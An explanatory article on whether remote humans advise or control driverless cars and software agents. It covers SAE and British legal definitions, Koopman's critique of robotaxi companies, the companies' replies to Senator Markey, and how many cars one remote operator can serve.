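# Advising or controlling autonomous agents, and who is responsible for what they do

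## What is the difference between advising a machine and controlling it?

Autonomous machines, such as driverless taxis and programs that write and run code, work without a person directing each step. Most eventually meet a situation they cannot handle and need a person's help. That person can advise the machine, by supplying information, a goal or a suggestion and leaving it to act, or control it, by taking over and acting in its place. Engineers have weighed these two designs since they began running robots under the sea and in space. Companies that run robotaxis and people who use software agents built on language models now face the same choice.

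A driverless taxi might stop because its software detects an object in the lane that looks too large to drive over. The software sends a request to an operations centre, where a person looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The car then drives itself. Its software sets the speed, keeps the car in its lane, and has to brake if a cyclist swerves in front of it.

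Suppose the operations centre also has a steering wheel and pedals with a live link to the car. The same person sees the same bag, takes the wheel and drives over it. If the cyclist swerves, that person has to notice on a screen and brake from miles away.

The car gets past the bag in both cases, but the cases differ in who handles execution, which means turning a chosen course into actions, moment by moment, with the power to alter or stop them. In the first case, the software executes and the person's input is advisory, meaning the machine takes it into account while choosing and carrying out its own actions. In the second, the person executes and the input is directive, because it sets the machine's actions directly.

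### Sense, plan, act

Engineers commonly divide a machine's work into three stages: sense, plan and act. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes them for a car. In the sense stage, the software takes in data from cameras and laser scanners, works out where the car is, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will move. In the plan stage, it picks a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then a speed for each part of that path. In the act stage, a controller operates the steering, throttle and brakes to keep the car on the planned path. The three stages repeat for as long as the car drives.

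A person can help at any stage of this cycle. Telling the car that an object is an empty bag corrects a result of sensing. Giving it a new path around roadworks contributes to planning. Remote steering goes straight to the act stage and overrides whatever the car's planner would have chosen.

The same cycle describes a language-model agent, which is software in which a language model chooses and takes actions in a loop. A coding agent senses by reading files and error messages, plans when the model picks the next step, and acts when it edits a file or runs a command. Suppose a user tells such an agent to delete some old customer records, and the agent finds two database tables with nearly the same name. It can ask which one the user means. After the user answers, the agent writes the deletion command, runs it and reads the result. If the user instead opens a terminal and types the command,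 the agent has no chance to notice that the live website still reads from the table.

An order can still be advisory input. If the user answers the agent with an exact command and the words "run this", the model receives that text as input and still produces the next action. It may run the command, change it, or report a problem with it. The remote worker's "proceed" to the stopped taxi can be advisory in the same way.

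Cars and coding agents differ in how long they can wait. A coding agent with a question can usually sit idle overnight without putting anyone at risk, but a taxi that waits in a traffic lane immediately obstructs other road users.

### The terms of the driving standard

The most widely used vocabulary for this comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers, and the document is a voluntary convention about words that imposes no safety requirements.

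Its central term is the dynamic driving task, which covers all the real-time work of driving. This includes steering, speeding up and slowing down, noticing, classifying and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or the horn. The task excludes strategic choices, such as where to go and when to leave, so a passenger who sends a taxi to the airport is not driving it.

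An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can do this whole task under the conditions its makers designed it for. Those conditions, which include roads, weather and time of day, are its operational design domain. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle needs to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. That may mean parking on the shoulder, or stopping in the lane if nothing better is possible.

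The standard defines remote assistance as a distant human providing "information or advice" to a vehicle in driverless operation, in response to an event, so that the trip can continue. SAE International adds that the automated driving system still performs the complete driving task while it receives this help, which may include revised goals. The empty bag is one of the standard's examples. In another, a car stops at unannounced roadworks and a remote worker gives it a new path around them. Choosing the destination does not count as remote assistance, even if the same employee does both jobs.

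Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all" of the dynamic driving task by a remote driver, or of the fallback when the automation fails. The remote driver does or completes the watching for objects and events, and has the authority to overrule the automated system on steering and speed. Under the standard, remote driving "is not driving automation". A remote driver need not be far away and may even be sitting in the back seat. An EU-funded glossary, FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), lists the 2021 wording of these definitions as the current consensus, although people still dispute some borderline cases.

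Some writers use "teleoperation" to mean remote driving and others use it for any remote support, so SAE International refuses to use the term. Shi and colleagues use it broadly, to cover both advice and direct control from a distance, which is more useful for comparing the two. "Control" is even more confusing. SAE International strongly discourages the word because its legal meanings have little to do with an engineer's control loop, and because saying that the driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that no human has any authority left. The person who tells the taxi to proceed has authority over it, even though that person does not execute the driving.

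### Three questions to ask of any design

The definitions are enough to classify the easy cases. For other designs, it helps to ask who starts the exchange, at which stage the human's input enters, and whether the machine may refuse it.

Who initiates human involvement determines which problems get human attention. If only the machine can request help, people see the situations its software classifies as difficult and miss those it gets wrong with high confidence. People can step in unprompted only if somebody is watching. SAE International's definition of remote assistance covers situations the automation has encountered and cannot manage. Shi and colleagues also count help that the remote worker initiates, such as deactivating a car after noticing a defect. Remote driving can also begin either way, or it can last a whole trip.

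Shi and colleagues distinguish assisting from driving solely by the stage at which the human's input enters the vehicle's system. The human is assisting if the vehicle processes the input only at the sense or plan stage, and driving if the input reaches the controller or the actuators directly. The equipment the human uses does not affect the classification. A remote worker who turned a steering wheel to indicate "I would go around this" would still be assisting if the car's software read the gesture as a hint about the object and then drove by itself.

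When a person intervenes at an earlier stage, the machine does more of the remaining work itself and has more chances to catch a human mistake. If a remote worker draws a path that runs into a parked van, a car that plans and acts for itself can detect the van and stop. If a remote driver steers at the van, the car has far less chance to prevent the collision. But early intervention is also risky, because advice about what the machine is seeing can corrupt the evidence it would use to check that advice. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an assistant marks an area as drivable, the system consequently ignores an object it had detected there, and its collision avoidance may no longer work. They conclude that the assistant must keep watching whenever advice takes a car outside its operational design domain.

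Whether a machine can refuse human input is separate from the stage at which that input enters, though the two usually go together. Under remote assistance, as Shi and colleagues describe it, the automation may verify the human's input, replan around it or override it. A remote driver's commands normally take effect, but the same paper allows for software in the vehicle that blocks steering commands likely to cause a collision, so a machine can refuse some directive input as well. SAE International also permits a highly automated car with ordinary controls to delay handing over to a person who asks for them, for example in the middle of a tight curve. A car designed to rely on a human as its fallback must hand over control on request, since the human may have felt a broken suspension part that the software does not monitor.

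The table applies the questions to the cases so far.

| Case | Who starts | Stage of entry | May the machine refuse? | Who executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote worker identifies the empty bag | Car's software | Sense | Yes, if it can still check the answer | Car's software |
| Remote worker draws a path around roadworks | Car's software | Plan | Yes, it can replan or stop | Car's software |
| Remote worker steers the car | Either | Act | Only through a separate safety system | Remote worker |
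| User answers the coding agent's question | Agent | Sense or plan | Yes | Agent |
| User types the command | User | Act | No, the command bypasses the agent | User |

### Where the contrast comes from

The first modern remote manipulators were purely directive. After 1945 the engineer Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, built mechanical arms that copied an operator's hand movements, so that people could handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Electrical links and television then let the operator move further away, and latency became a problem. Latency is the delay before the operator sees what has happened at the machine, or before the operator's input reaches it. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so an operator steering a machine there has to make a small move, wait to see what happened, and move again.

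The solution to the delay was to send instructions that the machine could carry out by itself. Thomas Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a chapter on research needs for space, calls this supervisory control, by analogy with a boss and a human subordinate. The supervisor sends goals, constraints, plans, suggestions and orders. The machine executes the task using that information "plus its own artificial sensing and intelligence", and reports its progress and difficulties. Sheridan traces the idea to work he published with a colleague named Ferrell in 1967. He notes that it helps even without a delay, because a machine on the spot can react to a slipping object faster than a distant person can. In today's terms this is mostly advisory input, though a supervisor who sends "orders" may expect the machine to obey them.

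*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the same problem for underwater vehicles and their arms. It is famous for its scale of ten levels of automation. In the version most people now cite, the computer offers no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it executes its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

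A scale like this is useful, but it doesn't consistently show who carries out a decision. Levels 2 to 4 describe only what the computer proposes, and later writers have filled the gap in different ways. *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018) uses a version in which the computer suggests an option and the human "makes and implements" the decision at one level, while at the next level up the computer implements it on approval. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels as those where a human does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. The two versions therefore disagree about who executes the decision at the bottom of the scale. The remote worker who draws a path around the roadworks has no obvious place on the usual version. The computer proposed nothing, which suggests level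 1, but level 1 also requires the human to take all the actions, and here the car is driving.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, fixed much of this by splitting the single scale across four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and executing. A designer can then automate each stage to a different degree. This makes the roadworks case easy to describe, with a human making the key decision and the machine doing nearly all the rest. Sense, plan, act is a similar division with fewer stages, and Shi and colleagues start from the 2000 model when they describe the remote operator's side.

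The single scale survived anyway. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) blames the scale for the belief that more automation must mean less human control. He proposes one axis for automation and another for human control, so that a design can score high on both. This is an improvement, but it still doesn't identify who executes the actions. A robot whose instruments follow a surgeon's hand movements and a machine that moves itself to meet a supervisor's goals could both score high on both axes, although the surgeon executes the actions and the supervisor does not.

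Shneiderman's criticism extends to SAE International's six levels of driving automation, which is only partly fair. SAE says its levels name divisions of labour and don't rank systems, and each level does specify who performs the driving task and who handles the fallback. A system that relies even occasionally on a remote human to take over the fallback is Level 3, however good it is otherwise, while one that handles its own fallback within its operational design domain is Level 4. Remote advice does not affect the level, so two fleets can both be Level 4 even if one asks a human for help once a month and the other every few miles. Scales adapted from SAE's have the same problem. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark of 416 tasks on 15 desktop applications, grades software agents on five levels inspired by SAE's, and at one of them the user does all the planning, though the agent can still be the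 one clicking the buttons.

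## Where does advice end and control begin?

Engineers have built designs that fall between clear advice, such as answering a question about an empty bag, and clear control, such as steering from an operations centre. Experts disagree about whether some of these designs count as advice or control. The label matters because the law usually requires far more of a driver than of an adviser.

### Six designs for remote help

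*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts the teleoperation designs in the research into six groups. It classes direct control, shared control and trajectory guidance as remote driving, and the other three as remote assistance.

| Design | What the human sends | What the car computes | Who avoids a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steering angle, throttle, brake, gear | Nothing about where to go | Human |
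| Shared control | The same commands | Whether each command is safe, and a correction if not | Human, with the car as backup |
| Trajectory guidance | A path, with a speed for each part of it | The steering and pedal inputs that follow it | Human |
| Waypoint guidance | Points on a map or camera image | Its own speed and exact line along those points | Car |
| Interactive path planning | A choice among paths the car proposes | The proposals, then a refined version of the chosen one | Car |
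| Perception modification | An outline around an object, marked as free space or obstacle | All the planning and driving, using the corrected map | Car, except where the human wrongly marks free space |

In direct control, the car streams its sensor data over a mobile network to a remote person, who drives it while watching screens. Safety depends heavily on low latency and a stable connection, and the remote driver is less aware of the surroundings than someone in the car. Researchers have tried to compensate with displays that predict where the car and nearby road users are about to be.

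Shared control keeps the wheel and pedals but adds software that can alter the operator's commands. The car needs working perception because the software needs the location of the obstacles or the free space. The systems in the survey all use model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the car's next few moments and picks the best inputs within set limits. In a version by Anderson and colleagues, the software continually estimates how risky the operator's steering is and takes more control of the steering as the risk rises. They tested it on a real vehicle with human operators, while other teams tested theirs only in simulation.

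In trajectory guidance, the operator sends the car a short plan and the car stabilises itself. Gnatzig and colleagues had the operator send segments several metres long, and the car stopped at the end of a segment if no new one had arrived. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the steering wheel and pedals, but their software turned every command into a trajectory that ended at a standstill. In both systems the operator still has to notice obstacles, because the car follows the plan it receives.

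Waypoint guidance can look almost identical to trajectory guidance on the operator's screen. The operator clicks some points, software joins them into a path, and the car plans its own trajectory along that path, deviating where its perception warrants it. Majstorović and colleagues also describe an older system, by Kay and Thorpe, in which the operator's waypoints each had a speed and the car followed them strictly. They classify that system as trajectory guidance because the car did no replanning. Two operators could therefore click the same points, and one would be driving while the other was assisting. Waypoint guidance copes better with network delay, but the operator is less able to intervene as conditions change, which can lead to slow stop-and-go driving.

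With interactive path planning, the car does more of the work before the operator gets involved. A search algorithm generates many feasible paths, groups similar ones, and offers the operator the best path from each group. After the operator picks one, the software smooths it and adjusts it to avoid obstacles.

In perception modification, the human does no planning. The operator looks at the car's map of objects with video laid over it, draws a polygon around a doubtful object, and approves the change. If that clears the path, the car continues. Majstorović and colleagues assume that this takes the operator the least work. That sounds plausible, but the amount of work is a poor guide to how much depends on the operator's decision.

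### The stage test

Shi and colleagues count input at the act stage as driving and anything earlier as assistance, so they would sort these designs in much the same way. Sending a complete trajectory is driving because it goes to the controller that carries it out, while sending waypoints is assistance because they go to a planner.

They look at the car's software because remote help makes up for particular parts of it that have failed or produced uncertain results. You can't tell much about which part that is from the operator's equipment, since an operator may use even a steering wheel only to indicate that an apparent obstacle is a shadow.

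German law already has a role that fits this test. Since 2021 the Road Traffic Act has provided for a "technical supervisor" who may approve a manoeuvre that a Level 4 vehicle proposes, or suggest another. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it could put someone at risk. Shi and colleagues classify the supervisor as a remote assistant. They reason that the supervisor's input can't go directly to the controls because the vehicle has to remain able to evaluate it.

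An engineer can apply the stage test by tracing where a signal goes, without guessing at anyone's intentions. The test also identifies who is driving at a given moment, but not who has to pay attention. While the car remains within its operational design domain, it can avoid collisions by itself, so an assistant may approve a manoeuvre and turn to something else. If advice takes the car outside that domain, the assistant has to watch continuously. Shi and colleagues still call this person an "assistant", though the job then includes much of the watching that a driver does.

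### Is the person who reads the traffic light driving?

Critics of the industry's vocabulary go further, and argue that even a person who answers one question may have done some of the driving. The argument uses SAE International's own definitions:

1. The dynamic driving task includes noticing, classifying and responding to objects and events.
2. Remote driving means performing part or all of that task in real time.
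3. A person who tells a car that the vehicle ahead is a school bus has classified an object for it.
4. That person has performed part of the task, and so has driven the car remotely.

SAE International would reject the conclusion, since it gives the empty bag as an example of assistance and says that the automated system performs the complete task while it receives help. These two claims seem incompatible if taken literally. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) noticed the problem in a footnote to *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*. On their reading, an assistant may classify an object but cannot give the classification to the car, because the car has to do that part itself, which would make the assistant useless. They admit that the right category is unclear and leave such systems at Levels 4 and 5.

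The problem also arises in international rule-making. A proposed change to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, part of the United Nations' work on vehicle rules, covers cases in which an automated system needs support for "tactical functions" while still performing the entire driving task. But that task includes tactical functions such as planning manoeuvres.

One response is to stress the words "real time". Bogdoll and colleagues note that remote assistance has no real-time requirement, and a car waiting at a standstill doesn't depend on anyone's reflexes. This weakens the second step of the argument when the car is stationary, but a wrong answer is still just as dangerous, because the car acts on it once it arrives.

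Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, has made the case against the industry in several essays. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, he argues that identifying a type of object or the state of a traffic signal is part of the dynamic driving task, even if it is not the whole of it. He also argues, without relying on SAE's wording, that a person who answers a request from the software affects what the car does and must therefore take due care. The software would not need an answer if it had enough confidence to act without one, and the request would be pointless if no answer could change the car's behaviour.

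Waymo told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that the human's information was "just one additional input". Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal has also, for decades, been just one of many computer inputs that determine the force at the wheels. He suggests that a Waymo car might drop to SAE Level 2, where a human shares the driving task, for the few tens of seconds when it receives help.

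The companies set out their position in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, writes that its system acts on a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". May Mobility writes that its software must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes advice that the system "can decide to use or reject". Aurora and Waymo both cite an industry consortium, AVSC (2023), which defines remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle".

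In its letter, Waymo also disputes Koopman's account of why cars send requests to people. Waymo says its software may request context even when it could confidently proceed, and that it resolves the vast majority of requests before a human answers. Koopman doesn't accept that this removes the human's responsibility. An answer requested out of caution can still change what the car does, and in that case the person who gave it played a part in what follows. He seems right about the requests that people answer. But people never answer a large share of requests, which is a good reason not to treat every request as evidence that the car could not proceed on its own.

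Most of the industry's reply concerns execution, where the companies have a strong case. Koopman himself accepts that Waymo's assistants aren't steering. The reply is weaker on whether the car can check the advice it gets. The companies' examples of refusal involve things the car can detect for itself. Motional says its car won't proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, and Waymo points to a video in which its car delays a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. But if the car asks for help because it can't read a traffic light, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. According to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, a Waymo car went through a red light in January 2024 because a remote operator had given it an incorrect command.

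*All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) proposes a broad test of whether the remote person's decision can harm road users, and suggests that all current assistance involving vehicle motion should probably count as driving. Koopman's later essay on human roles is more careful, and calls "driver or non-driver" the wrong question. It separates people who operate a machine, supervise it, make a decision at its request, respond to incidents, stand by, or do maintenance. The person who reads the traffic light is a decider, and has a real safety duty for that decision but not for the rest of the trip. "Decider" describes the job better than "driver", and keeps the part of his argument that the companies have not answered.

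### The British definition counts watching

The Law Commission, a public body that recommends legal reforms, draws the line in a different place. Its *Remote Driving Advice to Government* (2023) starts from the strict rule that anyone who does part of the driving takes on all of a driver's duties. Even a very small part is enough. For example, an English court convicted a drunk man who sat in the driving seat, released the parking brake and let the car roll 30 feet, although the steering was locked and the keys were not in the ignition.

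A driving instructor who only gives instructions is not a driver, and neither is a marshal who directs a reversing lorry, though either could cause a crash by giving bad advice. This counts against defining driving by the potential to cause harm. Koopman could reply that in both examples a human driver remains at the wheel and owes a duty of care to others, whereas a computer is not a legal person and has no such duty. That is a fair point about who should answer for bad advice, but it does not show that the adviser drove.

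The commission defines a remote driver as someone who steers, accelerates, brakes or releases a brake, or who monitors the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Someone who only advises an authorised vehicle to carry out a manoeuvre, and does not monitor it in this way, is an assistant.

The commission's original proposal counted monitoring only if the person could intervene by steering, braking or accelerating. Oxbotica, which develops self-driving technology, objected with the example of a remote worker who must flag obstacles that the car's perception misses but has no access to the driving controls. The car would not qualify as self-driving, because its safety depends on the worker. It would not have a driver either, so the proposed rules would ban it even if the arrangement was safe. The commission therefore widened the definition to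 cover any immediate, safety-critical input that makes the vehicle change speed or direction.

Oxbotica's worker is a driver under the Law Commission's definition, which is based on whether safety depends on a person noticing something in time. Under Shi and colleagues' stage test, which is based on where the input goes, the same worker is an assistant, because "there is an obstacle there" enters the car as perception. The Law Commission's test is more useful for deciding who needs rest breaks, a good view of the road and a reliable connection. The assistant who has to watch a car outside its design domain would probably count as a driver in Britain too, at least if the purpose of watching is to stop the car before it hits something.

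The British Standards Institution adopted this approach in its vocabulary for automated vehicles within months. The 2022 edition had followed SAE in defining remote driving as real-time performance of the dynamic driving task. Under BSI (2023), any one of steering, braking, removing a brake, accelerating or safety-critical monitoring is enough to count as remote driving. The new edition excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance, and drops the earlier statement that the automated system performs the complete driving task even when a human assists it. A person who reads a traffic light on request and then moves on to another car does none of the listed driving activities, which largely resolves the puzzle of how to classify that work.

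There is still little agreement on how to classify a remote stop button. Majstorović and colleagues classify the work of a person who can only trigger emergency braking or a similar safety manoeuvre as remote monitoring, which they separate from both driving and assistance. In a 2025 framework, Wolf and colleagues put a remotely initiated safe stop in a category of its own, "remote intervention". Shi and colleagues list deactivating a defective car as assistance. Under the British definition, anyone who watches the road in order to press the button in time is a driver. TRL, a transport research organisation, told the Law Commission that "advising" a car to make a minimal-risk manoeuvre would look very similar to braking if the manoeuvre were simply an emergency stop.

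The commission accepted that advice and control can be hard to tell apart, and concluded that the difference is "a matter of fact and degree" for a court to decide in each case. To make the distinction matter less, it also proposed that the same licensed organisation should be responsible for both kinds of remote work.

### An answer the car always obeys

The stage test is harder to apply when a car stops for an object and prompts a person to say whether it may drive over it. Suppose that answering "yes" deletes the object from the car's map. The answer enters at the sense stage, so under the test the person is assisting. But the planner now has a map without the object, and no later step can restore it, so for that object, answering "yes" works like pressing the accelerator.

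Perception modification can come close to control, because the human's polygon changes the map that the rest of the software uses. Shi and colleagues say that in planning, the car may verify, replan or override the human's input, but they don't say the same about sensing. In one sensing arrangement they describe, the human and the car perceive the surroundings independently, so the software can compare the human's answer with its own detection, unless it has overwritten that detection.

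One can test whether a car treats a human's answer as advice or as a command by keeping the answer fixed and changing what the sensors detect. If the operator says "yes, it's a bag" and the car still stops when its laser scanner detects something tall and solid, the answer is advice. If the car keeps driving regardless of what the scanner detects, the answer is a command, even though the car received it as perceptual information.

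This can't replace the stage test, because it would classify ordinary drivers as advisers. Oxbotica told the Law Commission that drivers of many modern cars "are only advising electronic systems" about steering and braking, and automatic emergency brakes will override someone who steers at a brick wall. But that person is still driving, because software that blocks an occasional dangerous command has not taken over choosing the speed and following the road. The same is true of the software in a shared-control car.

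Tracing the stage shows who executes the driving, while varying the sensor evidence shows who made a particular decision. A person can command one decision while the car does the driving. If the car accepts a "yes" about the bag without checking it, the car still sets its speed, stays in its lane and has to brake for a cyclist it detects. After a wrong answer about a red light, it still has to watch for cross traffic.

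Companies could find out which answers work as commands by feeding the software wrong ones and recording how often the car goes ahead anyway. Some companies already run a similar check. Waymo says its system is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, and that the company validates this in every software release. It could do the same for answers about traffic lights and school buses.

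## How do robotaxi companies divide the work, and can the humans keep up?

Most American robotaxi companies let their remote staff advise cars but not drive them. A small team can then support a large fleet if few cars need help at once. Waymo, the leading company, had about 70 people on duty for some 3,000 cars in February 2026. Two months earlier, during a power cut in San Francisco, its cars had sent more questions than staff could answer promptly, and some waited at dark junctions for a reply.

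### From the car's doubt to its next move

Waymo's *Fleet response*, a 2024 description of its remote assistance, gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. If the software cannot reliably identify which lane is closed, it sends a question to the operations centre. Waymo says in its letter to Senator Markey that each question goes only to an available agent who has passed the company's test for that type of request. The simplest requests are to check whether a car is occupied or clean, and the harder ones involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.

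The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software detects, and can rewind the video to find out how the situation arose. By comparing the two views, the agent can tell what the software has missed, such as a cone that appears in the video but not in the picture.

The human agent can answer the car in several ways. If the agent says that the left lane is closed, the car's planner still chooses what to do. The agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a truck needs to get through a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars don't normally drive across private driveways, but the agent's guidance lets the car use one to make room for the truck.

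Before the car moves, its software checks the agent's suggestion against what the sensors currently detect. If the software finds no safe way forward, the car stays where it is, and Waymo may have to send a roadside crew to collect it. One problem can take several exchanges. In Waymo's video of a car holding back for a cyclist, the car then reverses to make space, and the agent suggests merging back into the road.

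Waymo says the time between question and answer averages "a matter of seconds", and the software keeps working on the problem during that time. Once the car has moved on, the human agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car in the fleet. Nobody follows a particular car through its trip, so the person who answers usually knows only what the screen shows about the last few moments.

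This arrangement depends on the car detecting that it needs help. Passengers can call a separate support line, but that may not get the car moving. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a San Francisco man who sat in a stationary Waymo for about ten minutes while two vandals smashed its windscreen. He said he couldn't get customer service to move the car.

### Tesla's remote staff can drive

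Of the seven companies that Markey questioned, only Tesla said that its remote staff may drive a car that is in service. A Tesla operator responds to requests from the car's software or from a rider, and can give advice, change the route, restart a system, or "nudge" the car a short distance forwards or backwards. If nothing else works, the operator may take direct control, but only if the car is moving at no more than 2 miles per hour and its software grants access. The operator can then drive at up to 10 miles per hour. The system also checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands.

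Tesla allows this so that an operator can promptly move a car out of a bad position, without waiting for a firefighter or a Tesla employee to reach it. The low speed limit makes sense too, because the car keeps moving while the video travels to the operator. At 10 miles per hour, a delay of 300 milliseconds puts the car about 1.3 metres beyond where the operator sees it.

Waymo has built a much narrower tool for a similar problem. When a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it clears the lane. As of February 2026, agents had used this tool only in training. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, and that appears to be true of its actual service. But moving a car this way would be very close to what a Tesla operator does when nudging one.

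The other five companies say their remote staff cannot drive the vehicles at all. Zoox calls its remote workers "tacticians" and shows them what the software detects and plans to do next. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with each request for help, and the remote agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents can also approve a plan from the car, even one that goes outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

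Markey's staff followed up on the letters and published the results on 31 March 2026. The table combines the companies' letters with latency figures from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The latency figures are one-way, either from car to person or from person to car.

| Company | What remote staff contribute | Can they drive? | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|
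| Waymo | Answers, lane requests, proposed paths | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Advice, route changes, nudges | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Zoox | Assessments of a scene, suggested paths | No | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora | Information and advice to trucks | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggestions, approval of the car's plan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
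| Motional | Approval of the car's plan, or another plan | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | "Limited, structured input" | No | 200 ms |

Markey's office argues that this spread shows each company setting its own safety threshold. Its complaint about the lack of a standard is reasonable, though it acknowledges that no research has established what latency makes remote assistance dangerous. The office also exaggerates the importance of the difference between Waymo's centres. Working from the Philippines adds a tenth of a second in each direction to an exchange that takes several seconds, most of which the remote agent presumably spends looking and deciding. The extra delay hardly matters when the car is stationary. Delay matters far more when a person is steering remotely, so Tesla's latency is the most important missing figure.

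About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. No other company in the survey uses staff abroad. The agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, which Markey's office regards as a serious risk. Waymo replies that it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars operate, and that a US-based team handles collisions and other emergencies. A driving test covers little of what an agent does at a screen, but agents must know the local rules to help a car interpret a sign or signal. Outsiders can't tell how well Waymo's training teaches those rules.

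### How often do people help?

All seven companies refused to say how often their staff help the cars. Markey had asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's plan. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential, and Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies".

Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not "material", since its software settles most of them before anyone answers. This is a fair objection to the first half of Markey's question, but not to the second half, which is about the sessions where a person made a difference. Waymo could answer that half without counting the requests its software resolved alone.

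Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now. If the number of other requests had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by almost 90 percent. But the share would also have dropped if other requests had multiplied. The figures therefore show that Motional's cars got better at one task, but not how much help they need overall.

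In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, wrote in an online forum that people were remotely assisting its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. If each car needs a person 4 percent of the time, one person working without breaks can serve at most 25 cars. At 2 percent, the limit is 50. Cruise has since left the robotaxi business, and its rate is weak evidence about software written three years later.

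Staffing figures are almost as scarce. Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars at a public hearing in San Francisco in March 2026, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). But two weeks earlier the company had published figures of 3,000 cars and 70 people on duty, or about 43 cars per person. The true workload could be lower, because not all the cars are on the road at once, or higher, because some of the 70 people deal with collisions and the police instead of answering routine questions.

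The fleet has grown since then. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that Waymo had about 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. To keep 43 cars per person, Waymo would need about 93 people on duty for the current fleet and about 465 for the planned one. It expects to need fewer people because software improvements have reduced requests per mile.

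### How many machines can one person serve?

Researchers who study teams of robots use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can serve. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. The formula is:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a warehouse robot runs for 20 minutes before it gets stuck, and a worker needs 2 minutes to sort it out, the worker has time to help ten other robots while the first one runs. Counting the first robot, the fan-out is 11.

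The formula also shows why one person can advise many more cars than they can control. A remotely driven car has a neglect time of zero because it can't continue without its driver, so its fan-out is one. A company can raise fan-out by improving the software, which lengthens neglect time, or by helping its staff answer faster. Waymo measures its human agents on handling time as well as correctness. Motional's proposed plans presumably save time too, since approving a path is usually quicker than drawing one.

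Waymo hasn't published how long its cars drive between requests for help or how long each answer takes, so this example assumes an answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time. Seventy people can then give 140 answers a minute, and 3,000 cars can each ask about once every 21 minutes. The formula gives a fan-out of about 43 for a car that drives for nearly 21 minutes and then needs half a minute of help, which matches the number of cars per person.

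That is an upper limit that a team could not sustain, because each agent would be answering 120 questions an hour without a pause, or 900 in a shift of seven and a half hours. People doing this work seem to need regular rest. According to the companies' letters, May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, and Waymo lets tired agents log out at any time and passes their work to others. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

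With the same 70 people and 30-second answers, each car in a fleet of 20,000 could get help only about once every 2 hours and 20 minutes. Better software might make requests that rare on an ordinary day.

The larger problem is that fan-out assumes cars need help at different times. They usually do, because roadworks in Phoenix have nothing to do with a badly parked van in Los Angeles. But if a single event confuses many cars at once, the operators can be overwhelmed even when the average rate of requests is low.

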